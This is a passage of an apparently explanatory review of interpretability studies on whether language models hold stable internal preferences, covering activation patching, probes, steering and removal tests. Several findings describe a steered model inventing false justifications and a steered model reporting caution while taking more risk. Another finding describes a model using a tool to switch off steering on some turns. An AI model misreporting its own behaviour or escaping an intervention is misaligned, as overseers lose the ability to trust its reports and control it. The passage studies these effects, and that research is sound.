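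restoration = 1 − distance(original, patched) / distance(original, reworded)

For example, if the original statement always gets a 6 and the reworded one always gets a 2, the distance is 4. If the patched run always gives a 5, the remaining distance is 1 and restoration is 0.75. Negative restoration means the patch moved the ratings further from the original.

Intermediate scores are ambiguous. In this example, a patched run scores 0.5 if it always gives a neutral 4, but also if it gives 6 half the time and 2 the other half. In the first case the run has lost the original stance, while in the second it recovers that stance in half of the draws.

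In all four models, block outputs from the middle to late layers restored the original ratings best. Attention and feed-forward outputs had much weaker effects, and in the larger models they mostly moved ratings towards neutral.

The choice of statements limits what these results show about wording. Huang and colleagues excluded types of rewrite that caused very few flips. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, this left only the two types that reverse the meaning, and the team patched pairs in which the model's stance had reversed too. Restoring the original stance in such a pair undoes a correct response to a change in meaning. The evidence on rewrites that keep the meaning therefore comes from the two 4B models, with passives and both kinds of cleft for Gemma and only it-clefts for Qwen.

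### Why late patches work under every hypothesis

Both prompts end with the same token, so their activations at the final position are identical before the first layer. Copying one over the other at that point changes nothing, and restoration is 0. Copying the activation after the last layer always transfers the answer, so restoration is 1. The score therefore has to rise somewhere between the first and last layers, regardless of how the wording affected the model.

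The rise shows when information about the rest of the prompt reaches the final position. Attention may bring it there many layers after the network computed it. For the car question, three different processes could produce the same curve:

- The network forms the same favourable stance under both wordings. The word "motorists" adds a push towards "disagree", which attention carries to the final position in the middle layers.
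- The network evaluates the policy from the driver's side in an early layer, at the word "motorists". Attention carries this unfavourable evaluation to the final position in the middle layers.
- The network evaluates nothing. Attention carries traces of the word "motorists" to the final position, where they make "disagree" more probable.

The experiment does not favour any of the noise, context-relative or absence hypotheses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found sites sufficient to restore the original stance, but not where the computation that responds to wording begins.

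They also expected patching block outputs to do better than patching attention or feed-forward outputs. A block output contains everything the layers so far have added at that position, whereas an attention output contains only one layer's contribution. If ten layers each supplied a tenth of the difference between two runs, patching the eighth layer's block output would restore about 80% of it, and patching any single contribution would restore only 10%. The comparison does not show whether attention or feed-forward steps matter more.

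The curves looked similar for rewrites that keep the meaning and rewrites that reverse it. Huang and colleagues infer that both kinds of rewrite change the rating through largely the same mechanism. This may be right, but curves that all start at 0 and end at 1 tend to look alike. Huang and colleagues also cite a study of how models infer emotions, where patching likewise failed in early layers and worked from the middle layers onwards, so the pattern is not specific to political stance.

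Patching earlier positions would give more information about where the change in the answer originates. It requires wordings of equal length, such as "Cities should keep private cars out of their centres" and the same sentence with "motorists" in place of "cars", provided the model represents each word as one token. At the changed word, restoration starts at 1, because copying the activation there before the first layer in effect restores the original prompt. It falls as attention passes the word's influence to other positions. If restoration then peaks at the end of the sentence, the model probably gathers information about the whole statement there before producing a rating. A researcher could then place a probe at that position, although patching alone cannot show whether the gathered information is an evaluation.

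### How far apart paraphrases move

Liu and Chu studied the same question with factual tasks. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice collections into 12 prompt templates, and ran them on 11 models with up to four billion parameters. In one test they copied an activation from one template's run into another's and measured the remaining difference in the log probability of the correct answer. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on one collection of science questions:

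| Layer of the copied activation | Remaining difference | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 2.49 | 0% |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 71% |

If these are natural logarithms, a difference of 2.49 means that one template typically made the correct answer about 12 times as probable as the other. After copying at three quarters of the network's depth, the factor was about 2. The difference shrank as copying moved deeper in every combination of model and collection. Liu and Chu conclude that distance between activations causes prompt sensitivity. But here too, restoration has to be complete by the last layer, so the table mainly shows that the template's effect reaches the final position gradually.

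Their main argument concerns how this distance changes across layers. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations for two versions of a prompt, a linear approximation gives

change in log probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where the gradient g records how strongly the log probability responds to each number in the activation. The size of the change can then be no greater than

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller, but their product still rose. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, where the classifier groups similar inputs.

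If that is right, it counts against a simple version of the noise hypothesis in which paraphrases converge on one internal state. The measurements support it only weakly, because Liu and Chu report unscaled distances for the language models, although they scaled all vectors to the same length for the image classifier. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually become longer with depth, and the distance between two of them can grow even if the angle stays the same. Two activations 10 degrees apart are separated by a distance of 1.7 if each has a length of 10, and by 70 if each has a length of 400. Anyone repeating the analysis should report the angle as well.

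The upper limit is also a poor guide to the actual change, because an activation can move a long way at right angles to the gradient without affecting the answer. The change in log probability for a given pair of prompts is the same whichever layer the researcher uses for the approximation. A limit that rises with depth is therefore becoming less informative, and does not show that the two answers are moving further apart.

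Some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option, where a new line may be a more natural continuation than a letter. This could explain why, in all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the answer's score than the question did. In most cases, typing errors moved activations further than paraphrases did. The distance between activations therefore reflects spelling and layout as well as meaning, and a preference may depend on only a small part of that distance.

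### Asking for the right options or the wrong ones

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking a multiple-choice question. In one prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and pick out the correct options. In the other, they told it to pick out the wrong ones. Both prompts have the same answer key, since rejecting three of four options leaves the fourth, but they are not paraphrases because they call for different replies.

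The researchers added a token with no learned meaning to the end of every prompt and padded the instructions so that the token always occupied the same position. Its activation could still contain information from the whole prompt, so they could read and replace the model's state in one place. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the states for prompts labelled "correct" and "wrong" overlapped in early layers, separated clearly in middle layers, and separated less clearly towards the end. When the researchers shuffled these labels among the prompts ten times, the measured separation remained low.

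The depth at which prompts separate depends on how they differ. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues found that Chinese and English instructions were easy to tell apart at almost every depth. Prompts that asked for a direct answer and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer differed most in middle and late layers. If two wordings separate in the middle layers, a researcher therefore still has to show that the difference there is in stance rather than in language or planned style of reply.

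Gao and colleagues then exchanged the extra token's activations between the two prompts about each question, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen and 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B, and let the model write its reply. They had chosen these layers by the separation between activations, not by the effect on accuracy. The questions came from 17 subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from a Chinese medical examination. The table gives percentages before and after the exchange. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly under both kinds of prompt, divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

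| Model and test | Accuracy, asked for correct options | Accuracy, asked for wrong options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM, medical | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

All 12 figures rose, by between 0.9 and 5.3 points. The model always gave its most probable reply, so random sampling did not cause the changes. The states therefore affect the answer, but the direction of the changes makes it unlikely that they simply encode the answer. If they did, swapping them would swap the two accuracies. Qwen's accuracy on medical questions when asked for correct options would have fallen from 77.1% towards 74.4%, but it rose to 80.3%.

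One possible explanation is that a run with an exchanged state combines two attempts at the same question. Gao and colleagues tested this by letting ordinary runs of both kinds vote on the answers. On the medical questions, voting among ordinary runs gave an accuracy of 80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM, compared with 81.6% and 79.5% for voting among runs with exchanged states. The difference is about 14 of the 1,015 questions for Qwen and six for GLM, so combining attempts could explain nearly all of the gain from exchanging states. For Qwen on MMLU, the exchange increased the number of wrong options the model ruled out in 7.25% of cases and reduced it in 7.17%.

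Several controls address the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect:

- Adding the extra token barely changed accuracy in a separate test on the medical questions. GLM went from 812 correct answers to 810, and Qwen from 882 to 885.
- Replacing the state with zeros or with randomly drawn activations changed the replies much more than the exchange did. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged reply, the median similarity was 0.66 for zeros, 0.62 for random activations and 0.88 for the exchange.
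- Exchanging activations at the last ordinary token of the prompt had little effect, with a median similarity of 0.98.
- When the researchers moved the extra token to an earlier place in the prompt, more than 95% of replies after an exchange were incoherent or unusable.

The random control is weaker than it appears because the researchers drew the random activations separately for each layer, giving the model a combination of states that no real prompt would produce. A closer control would exchange states between two differently worded prompts that both ask for correct options, such as the two that Gao and colleagues used. If this exchange changed the answers just as often, the effect would come from mixing any two runs, not from asking for wrong options.

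For the car question, one of the equivalent prompts would ask which of several traffic policies a city should adopt, and the other would ask which it should reject. If the noise hypothesis is right, both prompts should lead to the same ranking of the policies in the middle layers. The states would still differ because the prompts request different replies, so separation between them doesn't show whether the rankings match. A researcher would have to read the ranking from each state with a probe.

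### Unstable interactions beneath the same answer

A model can also give the same answer to two prompts for different reasons. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested for this in 50 open models by hiding words of a question and recording how the answer changed. An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. For two words it is

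interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer with only those words visible. In the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, neither word has that meaning alone. If v were 2.0 with both words, 0.5 and 0.4 with one, and 0.3 with neither (invented figures), the interaction would be 1.4. Larger groups follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting, and all the interactions together add up exactly to the model's score for the full question. Most of them are close to zero, so Qin and colleagues studied only the few large ones.

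Qin and colleagues asked each question in five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the template changed, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. They counted an interaction as stable if it kept its sign and changed by less than a factor of two. In examples where the model gave the same answer under both templates, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable. Across all the questions where the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable.

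The overall measure divides the change in each interaction by its average size under the two templates. It runs from 0, for no change, to 2, for a reversed sign. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even 1.27 is high, since a model would get that score if every large interaction shrank to about 22% of its original size. Larger models, models trained to follow instructions, and models given worked examples in the prompt were steadier.

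The noise hypothesis predicts a steady interior beneath varying answers, and these results show the reverse. However, Qin and colleagues calculated the interactions entirely from the model's outputs on partly hidden questions, without examining activations. Their study therefore describes how the answer depends on combinations of words but does not show what each layer does. If a model's preference is the total of these interactions, it can also stay stable while the individual interactions change, just as 3 + 2 and 6 − 1 both make 5.

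The calculation itself may produce some of the instability. An interaction among four words combines 16 outputs. If a change of template altered each output independently by a typical amount s, the interaction would typically change by √16 × s, or 4s. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 outputs, so it would typically change by 32s. This would make interactions among many words the least stable, which is what Qin and colleagues found. Real changes to the outputs are probably not independent, so the actual factor may be smaller.

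### What factual tasks can show about values

In these four studies, only Huang and colleagues asked for opinions. The others mainly used questions with correct answers, including some on ethics. Gao and colleagues included the MMLU subject "moral disputes", but its questions have an answer key, and a model can answer them by knowing what philosophers have argued.

Studies of factual questions give evidence about the mechanisms that all answers share. Attention moves information to the final position in the same way for a science question and a policy statement, and changing the layout can make an answer letter less probable in both. These studies also show which measurements are likely to mislead in a study of values, such as unscaled distances or patches at the final position.

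Results on factual questions are weaker evidence about stances. Training on biology texts favours representing the right answer in the same way however the question is worded, because the fact does not depend on the wording. People expressing opinions often choose words that fit their side, so a model may learn to associate "motorists" with opposition to traffic restrictions. Wording could then affect the answer to a value question earlier in the network than the answer to a factual one. Even if factual judgements turned out to be stable until the last layers, researchers would have to test stances separately.

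### A proposed comparison of readouts, layer by layer

None of the four studies tracked a readout of stance across the network's layers. The experiment proposed below would do this by comparing readouts with ratings of policy statements, as planned in the previous section, but at every layer.

The researcher trains a separate preference probe for each layer, with the same precautions about labels and unseen wordings as before. Each probe needs one version for the end of the statement and another for the final position of the prompt. Using the final position alone would be misleading because in early layers it contains little information about the statement. For each layer, the researcher then calculates the share of the readouts' variance that comes from wording, and the correlation, across statements, between the change in readout and the change in rating when the wording changes.

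| Hypothesis | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Wording share well below that of the ratings. Changes in readout hardly predict changes in rating. | Wording share rises to that of the ratings. Changes in readout predict changes in rating. |
| Context-relative | Wording share already close to that of the ratings. Changes in readout predict changes in rating, including on new statements in the same context. | Little further change. |
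| Absence | Readouts predict ratings of unseen wordings no better than a text encoder does. | Readouts follow the rating that the model is about to give. |

For passives, the wording share in Gemma-3-4B's ratings is 21%. The noise hypothesis would fit if the share were 5% in the middle layers and rose to 21% near the end. A share of about 20% from the first layer onward, measured with an accurate probe, would count against it.

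Before drawing the second conclusion, the researcher should check for misreading by asking the model a factual question about each statement, such as whether the proposal would keep private cars out of the centre. The researcher should then group the wordings that the model misreads separately. If the early differences occur only in that group, the noise hypothesis is still viable.

The noise hypothesis also implies that a readout from the middle layers would measure the preference before wording disturbs it, so it should predict the rating of a new wording better than a readout from the last layer does. As with any steady readout, this result would support the hypothesis only if the middle-layer readout also does better than a text encoder trained on the same ratings.

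## Testing whether the representation drives choice

A probe can predict a model's preferences accurately on new topics and in every wording even if the model never uses the direction the probe found. In that case, the probe's consistent results would not explain the model's answers. Steering tests whether the direction can change a choice. Steering has worked well on some models and failed on others. Even where it works, further tests are needed to show whether the direction normally affects choices.

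### Why a readable direction may have no effect

By the linear approximation used earlier for prompt sensitivity, adding c·w to an activation changes the log-odds of a choice by about c × (g · w), where the gradient g measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. Training a probe does not involve g, because the regression only finds numbers that vary with the model's preferences. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that always rise and fall together. If the probe reads only the first and the later layers use only the second, then w is (1, 0), g is (0, 1) and their product is zero, so steering along w changes none of the choices even though the probe predicts them all.

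A readout can also be a consequence of the choice. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-8B from simulated conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. The direction is the average change in activations from before to after the words that satisfied the rule. Steering up this direction made the model less likely to correct itself on mathematics problems, and steering down made it more likely.

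Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word over others. When they filled in each option as the model's answer, the preferred word had the highest readout in 36% of trials, up from 21% before training. But steering an option upwards while the model read the list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable a word is. Someone who had only the readouts could easily have mistaken the axis for a preference direction.

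### Steering choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues tested their preference direction by having Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks. They added the direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. Adding the same amount at every token would push both tasks the same way and do little to change which one the model chose. They set the strength c as a fraction of the average length of an activation at the layer where they intervened.

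They ran every pair in both orders and steered each position in turn, so that any bias toward the first task would cancel out. They also steered along a random direction at the same strength to check whether any disturbance of that size would change the choice.

Layer 23 was chosen for steering after a trial on 50 pairs of tasks. On another 150 pairs, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. Steering along the random direction had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so it could overcome a strong initial preference.

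The figures of 0.01 and 0.99 probably overstate the effect slightly, because Gilg and colleagues chose the range of strengths after looking at the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the trial. However, neither problem could plausibly produce a change from almost never to almost always.

Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the direction from one could stop the model from choosing it, but adding the direction made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, so adding the direction can't raise their value much. The direction might also be better at marking tasks to avoid than at ranking acceptable ones.

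The probe predicted utilities best at layer 32, but steering worked best in layers 17 to 26, perhaps because the model has largely made its evaluation by layer 32. This may also explain why steering had a weaker effect in the project's earlier report, which used a probe from layer 31. In that report, steering at 3% of the activation's length changed the probability of choosing a task by only about 17 percentage points, even though the researchers had selected pairs of tasks on which the model had no firm preference, which should have been easier to influence.

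Steering along the direction also changed Gemma's choices when a prompt gave it a different persona. Gilg and colleagues tried six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a character who enjoys cruelty. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95, although they had trained the probe only on the default assistant.

The cruel character chose the harmless task when that task was steered upwards. If steering only made the model follow the persona prompt more closely, it would have pushed the character towards the harmful task whichever task was steered. Steering also worked nearly as well when the persona prompt came earlier in the conversation, with probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90 compared with 0.06 to 0.94.

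### The failure on a larger model

The probe predicted preferences better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, but steering Qwen along the probe's direction had almost no effect. Gilg and colleagues measured the swing, the probability of choosing the steered task at steering strength +c minus the probability at −c. At a strength of 0.05, the swing was 0.94 for Gemma and ranged from −0.05 to 0.06 across six layers of Qwen. Raising the strength on Qwen as far as 2, which adds a vector twice as long as the activation, gave swings of only 0.05 to 0.17, with no clear trend.

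The test used only ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but ten pairs would have been enough to detect an effect as large as Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues point out that steering along a single direction tends to work less well in mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen, where each token passes through only some parts of a layer.

The choice of layers could also explain why steering failed in Qwen. The six layers tested were at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the network's depth. In Gemma, steering worked best at layers between 27% and 42%, a range the Qwen test skipped. The failure shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee an effective intervention, but it does not establish that the direction plays no part in Qwen's choices. The obvious next step would be to test layers between 25% and 50% of the depth.

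### Different internal states behind the same text

Steering can change what a model writes, and the model may then base its choice on its own words. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated the effect of those words from the effect of the internal state. They used the key-value cache, where a model stores numbers computed for earlier tokens so that attention can use them later. The same text normally produces the same cache, but a researcher who steers the model while it processes a text can change the cache without changing the text.

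They first computed a valence direction, meaning a direction from bad to good. It was the difference between average activations for short passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. They then told the model that it was visiting two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and had it write a few sentences on each of six visits to each zone. The model wrote all of this without steering. Berg and Kaiser ran the finished text through the model again, steering only during the passages about one zone. They then switched steering off and asked in which zone the model would continue. If S is the steered zone and U the other, then

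margin = log p(S) − log p(U)

effect = margin with the steered cache − margin with the unsteered cache

In OLMo-2-32B, the effect rose steadily as the dose went from negative to positive, while random directions had small effects centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects in five of the seven open-weight models they tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma result is surprising because steering on task choices worked so well in that model. But Berg and Kaiser steered at layer 31, beyond the range of layers where Gilg and colleagues found the strongest effects, and they used a different direction and a different kind of choice.

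Several checks make simpler explanations unlikely:

- If steering only made a zone's name more likely to appear in the answer, it would do so for any question. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one originally.
- Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects at the same strength in the five models with robust effects.
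- Most models could still repeat an earlier passage accurately, so steering had not simply damaged their record of the text.

Berg and Kaiser also compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B. Valence had little effect on choices in the base model, which had only learned to continue text. Most of the increase came with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more probable. The valence directions computed at the different stages were almost identical, so the base model already had the representation before it had much effect on choices.

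The base model also made little use of openly positive or negative descriptions when choosing a zone. Preference training may therefore have strengthened the role of valence and also taught the model to use earlier text when answering such questions.

It is less clear that the preference belongs to the model. When the same passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them affected the model's own choice by about the same amount, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. Steering also shifted predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone, at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which affects predictions about what anyone would choose.

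In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to switch off steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random steering. The model's context here included the text it had written while steered, which may have prompted it to use the tool.

The zone experiments create a preference between two names that had no value before the conversation. They show that a state left over from earlier text can determine a later choice, which the context-relative hypothesis requires. They do not test whether a model has preferences that persist across conversations.

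### A general signal for good, true and yes

If a direction represents favourability in general, steering along it could make a model favour anything. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) reports such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Lu and colleagues asked the model to support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, the activations' position along this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer.

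Steering along the same direction changed both whether the model called a news headline positive or negative and whether it chose words like "correct" or "incorrect". Steering had no significant effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana", so the direction does not simply favour one answer position. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

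Lu and colleagues support the link with truth partly with a correlation of 0.995 between readouts on this axis and on an axis derived from true and false statements about the alphabet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if true and false statements form two tight groups that lie far apart, any two axes that separate the groups will correlate almost perfectly, even if they order the statements within each group differently. The steering results are better evidence. When the model was steered towards a false answer, it often made up a reason to support it. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h".

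In another test, the model wrote open-ended evaluations of controversial statements. Steering along the axis made it argue for or against a statement, depending on the direction. The axis therefore influences whether the model takes a favourable stance, but it does not contain a stance on any particular issue.

A model's values would lie in the process that gives some options high readouts and others low ones, and steering bypasses that process. Similarly, changing an item's price in a shop changes whether people buy it, but doesn't show how the shop set the original price. The results under different personas support this reading, because steering along the same direction made Gemma choose tasks that went against the persona it was playing.

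For the car question, a researcher can steer the model on both the original proposal and its reverse, "Cities should open their centres to private cars". If a positive dose makes the model agree with both, the direction represents approval or agreement in general. A direction specific to this policy should increase agreement with closing city centres to cars and reduce agreement with opening them.

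### Moving what a model reports and what it does

Proponents of the noise hypothesis often assume that one preference underlies several kinds of output, including ratings and choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by applying the same steering while models answered questionnaires and while they made risky decisions. In one decision task, the model chose how many cards to turn over for points, at the risk of finding a losing card. In the other, it chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. The researchers tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters and built steering directions from four kinds of source.

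The table gives the median effects in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on decisions | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 on a personality questionnaire, 33.4 on a risk questionnaire |
| The model's own decisions in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
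| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering the models with directions derived from descriptions of people made them describe themselves as greater risk-takers but did not make them take greater risks. Directions derived from the models' own decisions increased the risks they took without changing their self-descriptions in this way.

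Only the directions based on task instructions affected both outputs, but much of their effect on decisions came from surface cues. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such cues, including a tendency to choose larger quantities, only 32% of that effect remained, compared with 74% for directions based on the models' own decisions. However, the decision-based directions had only 7% of their original effect when applied to the other task. A direction that made a model turn over more cards hardly changed how far it pumped the balloon, so it probably does not represent a general preference for risk.

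They also combined one direction that affected decisions with one that affected self-reports:

combined direction = (1 − β) · decision direction ± β · self-report direction

They varied β from 0.3 to 0.7 and rescaled the result. With a plus sign, both outputs moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could then report more caution while taking more risk.

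These results are evidence against the idea that a single risk preference drives both reports and decisions in these four models. They may not apply to larger models or to other preferences. In Gemma, the direction that Gilg and colleagues derived from choices also changed what the model reported about its willingness to do tasks.

The safest approach is to test every kind of output that a claim covers. Steering along a direction might change whether a model agrees with closing a city centre to traffic but have no effect when the model chooses between traffic plans. In that case, the change in agreement would not be enough evidence that the model prefers the policy.

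### Being able to cause a choice and normally causing it

Whether a direction normally affects choices depends on how much the readouts vary without steering. If the log-odds change by k for each unit of readout, then

typical natural effect = k × typical natural variation in the readout

steering effect = k × size of the steering dose

A large steering effect could therefore come from a dose far outside the natural range. If the length of a Gemma activation were spread evenly over its 5,376 dimensions, the component along any one direction would typically be 1/√5,376 of the total, or about 1.4%. Gilg and colleagues used doses of up to 6%, more than four times as much, to move the probability of choosing a task from 0.01 to 0.99. This comparison is rough because real activations are not spread evenly. Researchers should measure how much readouts normally differ between options and report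 doses as multiples of that difference. Kocielnik and colleagues did something similar, setting their main dose at one standard deviation of the activations along each direction, although they added it at several layers.

Strong steering can also put a network into states that ordinary text never produces. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma and asked it to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, its answers ranged from 0 to 12. At a steering strength of 0.10, about a tenth of its replies to the task choices were incoherent. Lu and colleagues found that the model's reasoning worsened as they pushed it to more extreme positions. They classed only 37% of its arguments as sound under the strongest positive steering.

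A graded dose-response partly answers this objection. If steering worked only by disrupting the network, small doses would probably do little, and there would be no reason for positive and negative doses to produce opposite choices. Berg and Kaiser found effects that grew with the dose and reversed with its sign, which is hard to attribute to disruption alone. The slope at small doses also gives an estimate of k. Suppose the readouts for two wordings of the car question differ by 0.04, as in the earlier example, and k is 2. The log-odds of agreeing then differ by 0.08, which would move an even chance to only 52%. A high dose of steering could therefore reverse the answer even though the natural difference between the wordings barely affects it.

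In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared directions for many emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived the directions from stories, without using the model's preferences. They then had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Without steering, activities with high readouts for "blissful" tended to score high, and those with high readouts for "hostile" tended to score low.

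Steering along the "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to take an option from an even chance of winning a comparison to about 77%. The "hostile" direction lowered scores by 303 points, enough to reduce an even chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion correlated closely with how its readouts correlated with preferences without steering (r = 0.85).

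This makes it less likely that the readouts merely accompany the choice, since there would then be no reason to expect the best predictors to be the most effective interventions. But the 35 results are probably not independent, because directions for pleasant emotions are likely to resemble each other. They may all reflect one general valence signal. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered at half the average length of an activation, so the effect sizes do not show how much valence contributes to choices in ordinary use.

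Removal tests ask more directly whether a model needs a direction. If ŵ is the direction scaled to length one, the researcher replaces each activation x with

x − (ŵ · x) ŵ

which sets its component along the direction to zero. If the model chose between tasks by comparing this component, it would no longer be able to tell them apart. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from every token in Gemma, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. This held even at layer 23, where steering had worked best.

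As a control, removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of choices, more than removing the preference direction did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, some of which a random removal disrupts. But a random direction should overlap only slightly with any of them, so the size of the effect still needs explaining.

The steering result and the removal result could both occur because the direction is one of several that contribute to the choice. Suppose ten directions each contribute 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing a task, for a total of 3 and a probability of 95%. Removing one direction lowers the probability only to 94%. But steering that adds or subtracts 20 times the direction's natural contribution changes the log-odds by 6, which raises the probability above 99.9% or lowers it to 5%. Researchers could test this explanation by removing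 a growing number of preference-related directions together. If this explanation is right, choices should change little at first and then increasingly as fewer directions remain.

Activation patching avoids artificial doses because it uses activations the model itself produced. Gilg and colleagues ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one order to the other. This reversed the model's choice in more than half of cases in layers 28 to 34, but almost never in layers up to 24. The activation at the end of the message therefore affects the choice in ordinary use.

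The copied activation may affect the choice for a reason that has little to do with evaluation. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, copying a signal for that task's quality should leave the choice unchanged, while copying a signal for "second task" would reverse it, because a different task is now second. The activation may therefore mainly record which position the model has already chosen. Copying the whole activation also transfers far more than the component along the preference direction.

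### Testing the difference between two wordings

None of these experiments shows that a model's readouts are constant without steering, because a direction can affect choices even if its readout varies. Supporting the noise hypothesis requires evidence both that the direction affects choices and that its readout stays steady across wordings.

A researcher could test them together by exchanging only the component along the preference direction between two wordings. For the car question, this means replacing the activation x at the end of the motorist wording with

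x + (ŵ · x_plain − ŵ · x) ŵ

where x_plain is the activation at the end of the plain wording. The change is exactly as large as the natural difference between the two wordings, and the rest of the activation stays the same. As a control, the researcher makes an exchange of the same size along a random direction.

If the answer changes from "disagree" to "agree", the difference in readout helped cause the difference in answers. This favours the context-relative hypothesis over the noise hypothesis, unless the model misread the motorist wording. If the readouts are already nearly equal, swapping them will change almost nothing, as the noise hypothesis predicts. That result supports the noise hypothesis only if ordinary steering at the same place can change the answer, since otherwise the direction may have no effect there.

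The absence hypothesis could also explain a change of answer, because the word "motorists" might lower a general signal for agreement without the model evaluating the policy. Reversing the proposal, so that it lets drivers into the centre, can also help distinguish these explanations. If the drop comes from evaluating the policy from the driver's side, "motorists" should raise the readout for the reversed proposal. If the word only makes agreement less likely, the readout should fall for both proposals.

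## Changing the persona, the conversation and the role

Rewording a question is a mild test of whether a preference is stable, because the content stays nearly the same and the model answers as the same assistant. Harder tests change the context, for example by telling the model to answer as a taxi driver or by putting a long conversation before the question. The answers often change in these tests, and the readouts may or may not change with them.

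### A shared direction and a shared preference

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the default assistant's choices, then has the model play a taxi driver who opposes limits on cars. The invented numbers below show the utilities fitted to each persona's choices and two sets of readouts the probe might produce while the model plays the driver.

| Policy | Assistant's utility | Driver's utility | Readout if one preference persists | Readout if only the direction is shared |
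|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to cars | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Widen the pavements | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cut parking charges | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

If the assistant's preference persists when the model plays the driver, the driver's answers are a performance, and the model still evaluates the policies as the assistant does. If the two personas share only the direction, the model uses the same internal scale for both but places the policies differently on it.

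The model might also represent the driver's preferences along a different direction. A probe trained on the assistant would then not help predict the driver's choices, although a new probe trained on the driver would work.

Paraphrased prompts cannot separate these cases because they give the model no reason to represent a different preference. Assigning the model a persona with opposite preferences gives it such a reason. If the noise hypothesis is meant to cover every context, the readouts should still match the assistant's preferences whatever the persona chooses. The context-relative hypothesis is compatible with the assistant and the persona sharing a preference direction or having separate ones.

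### An evil persona on the assistant's probe

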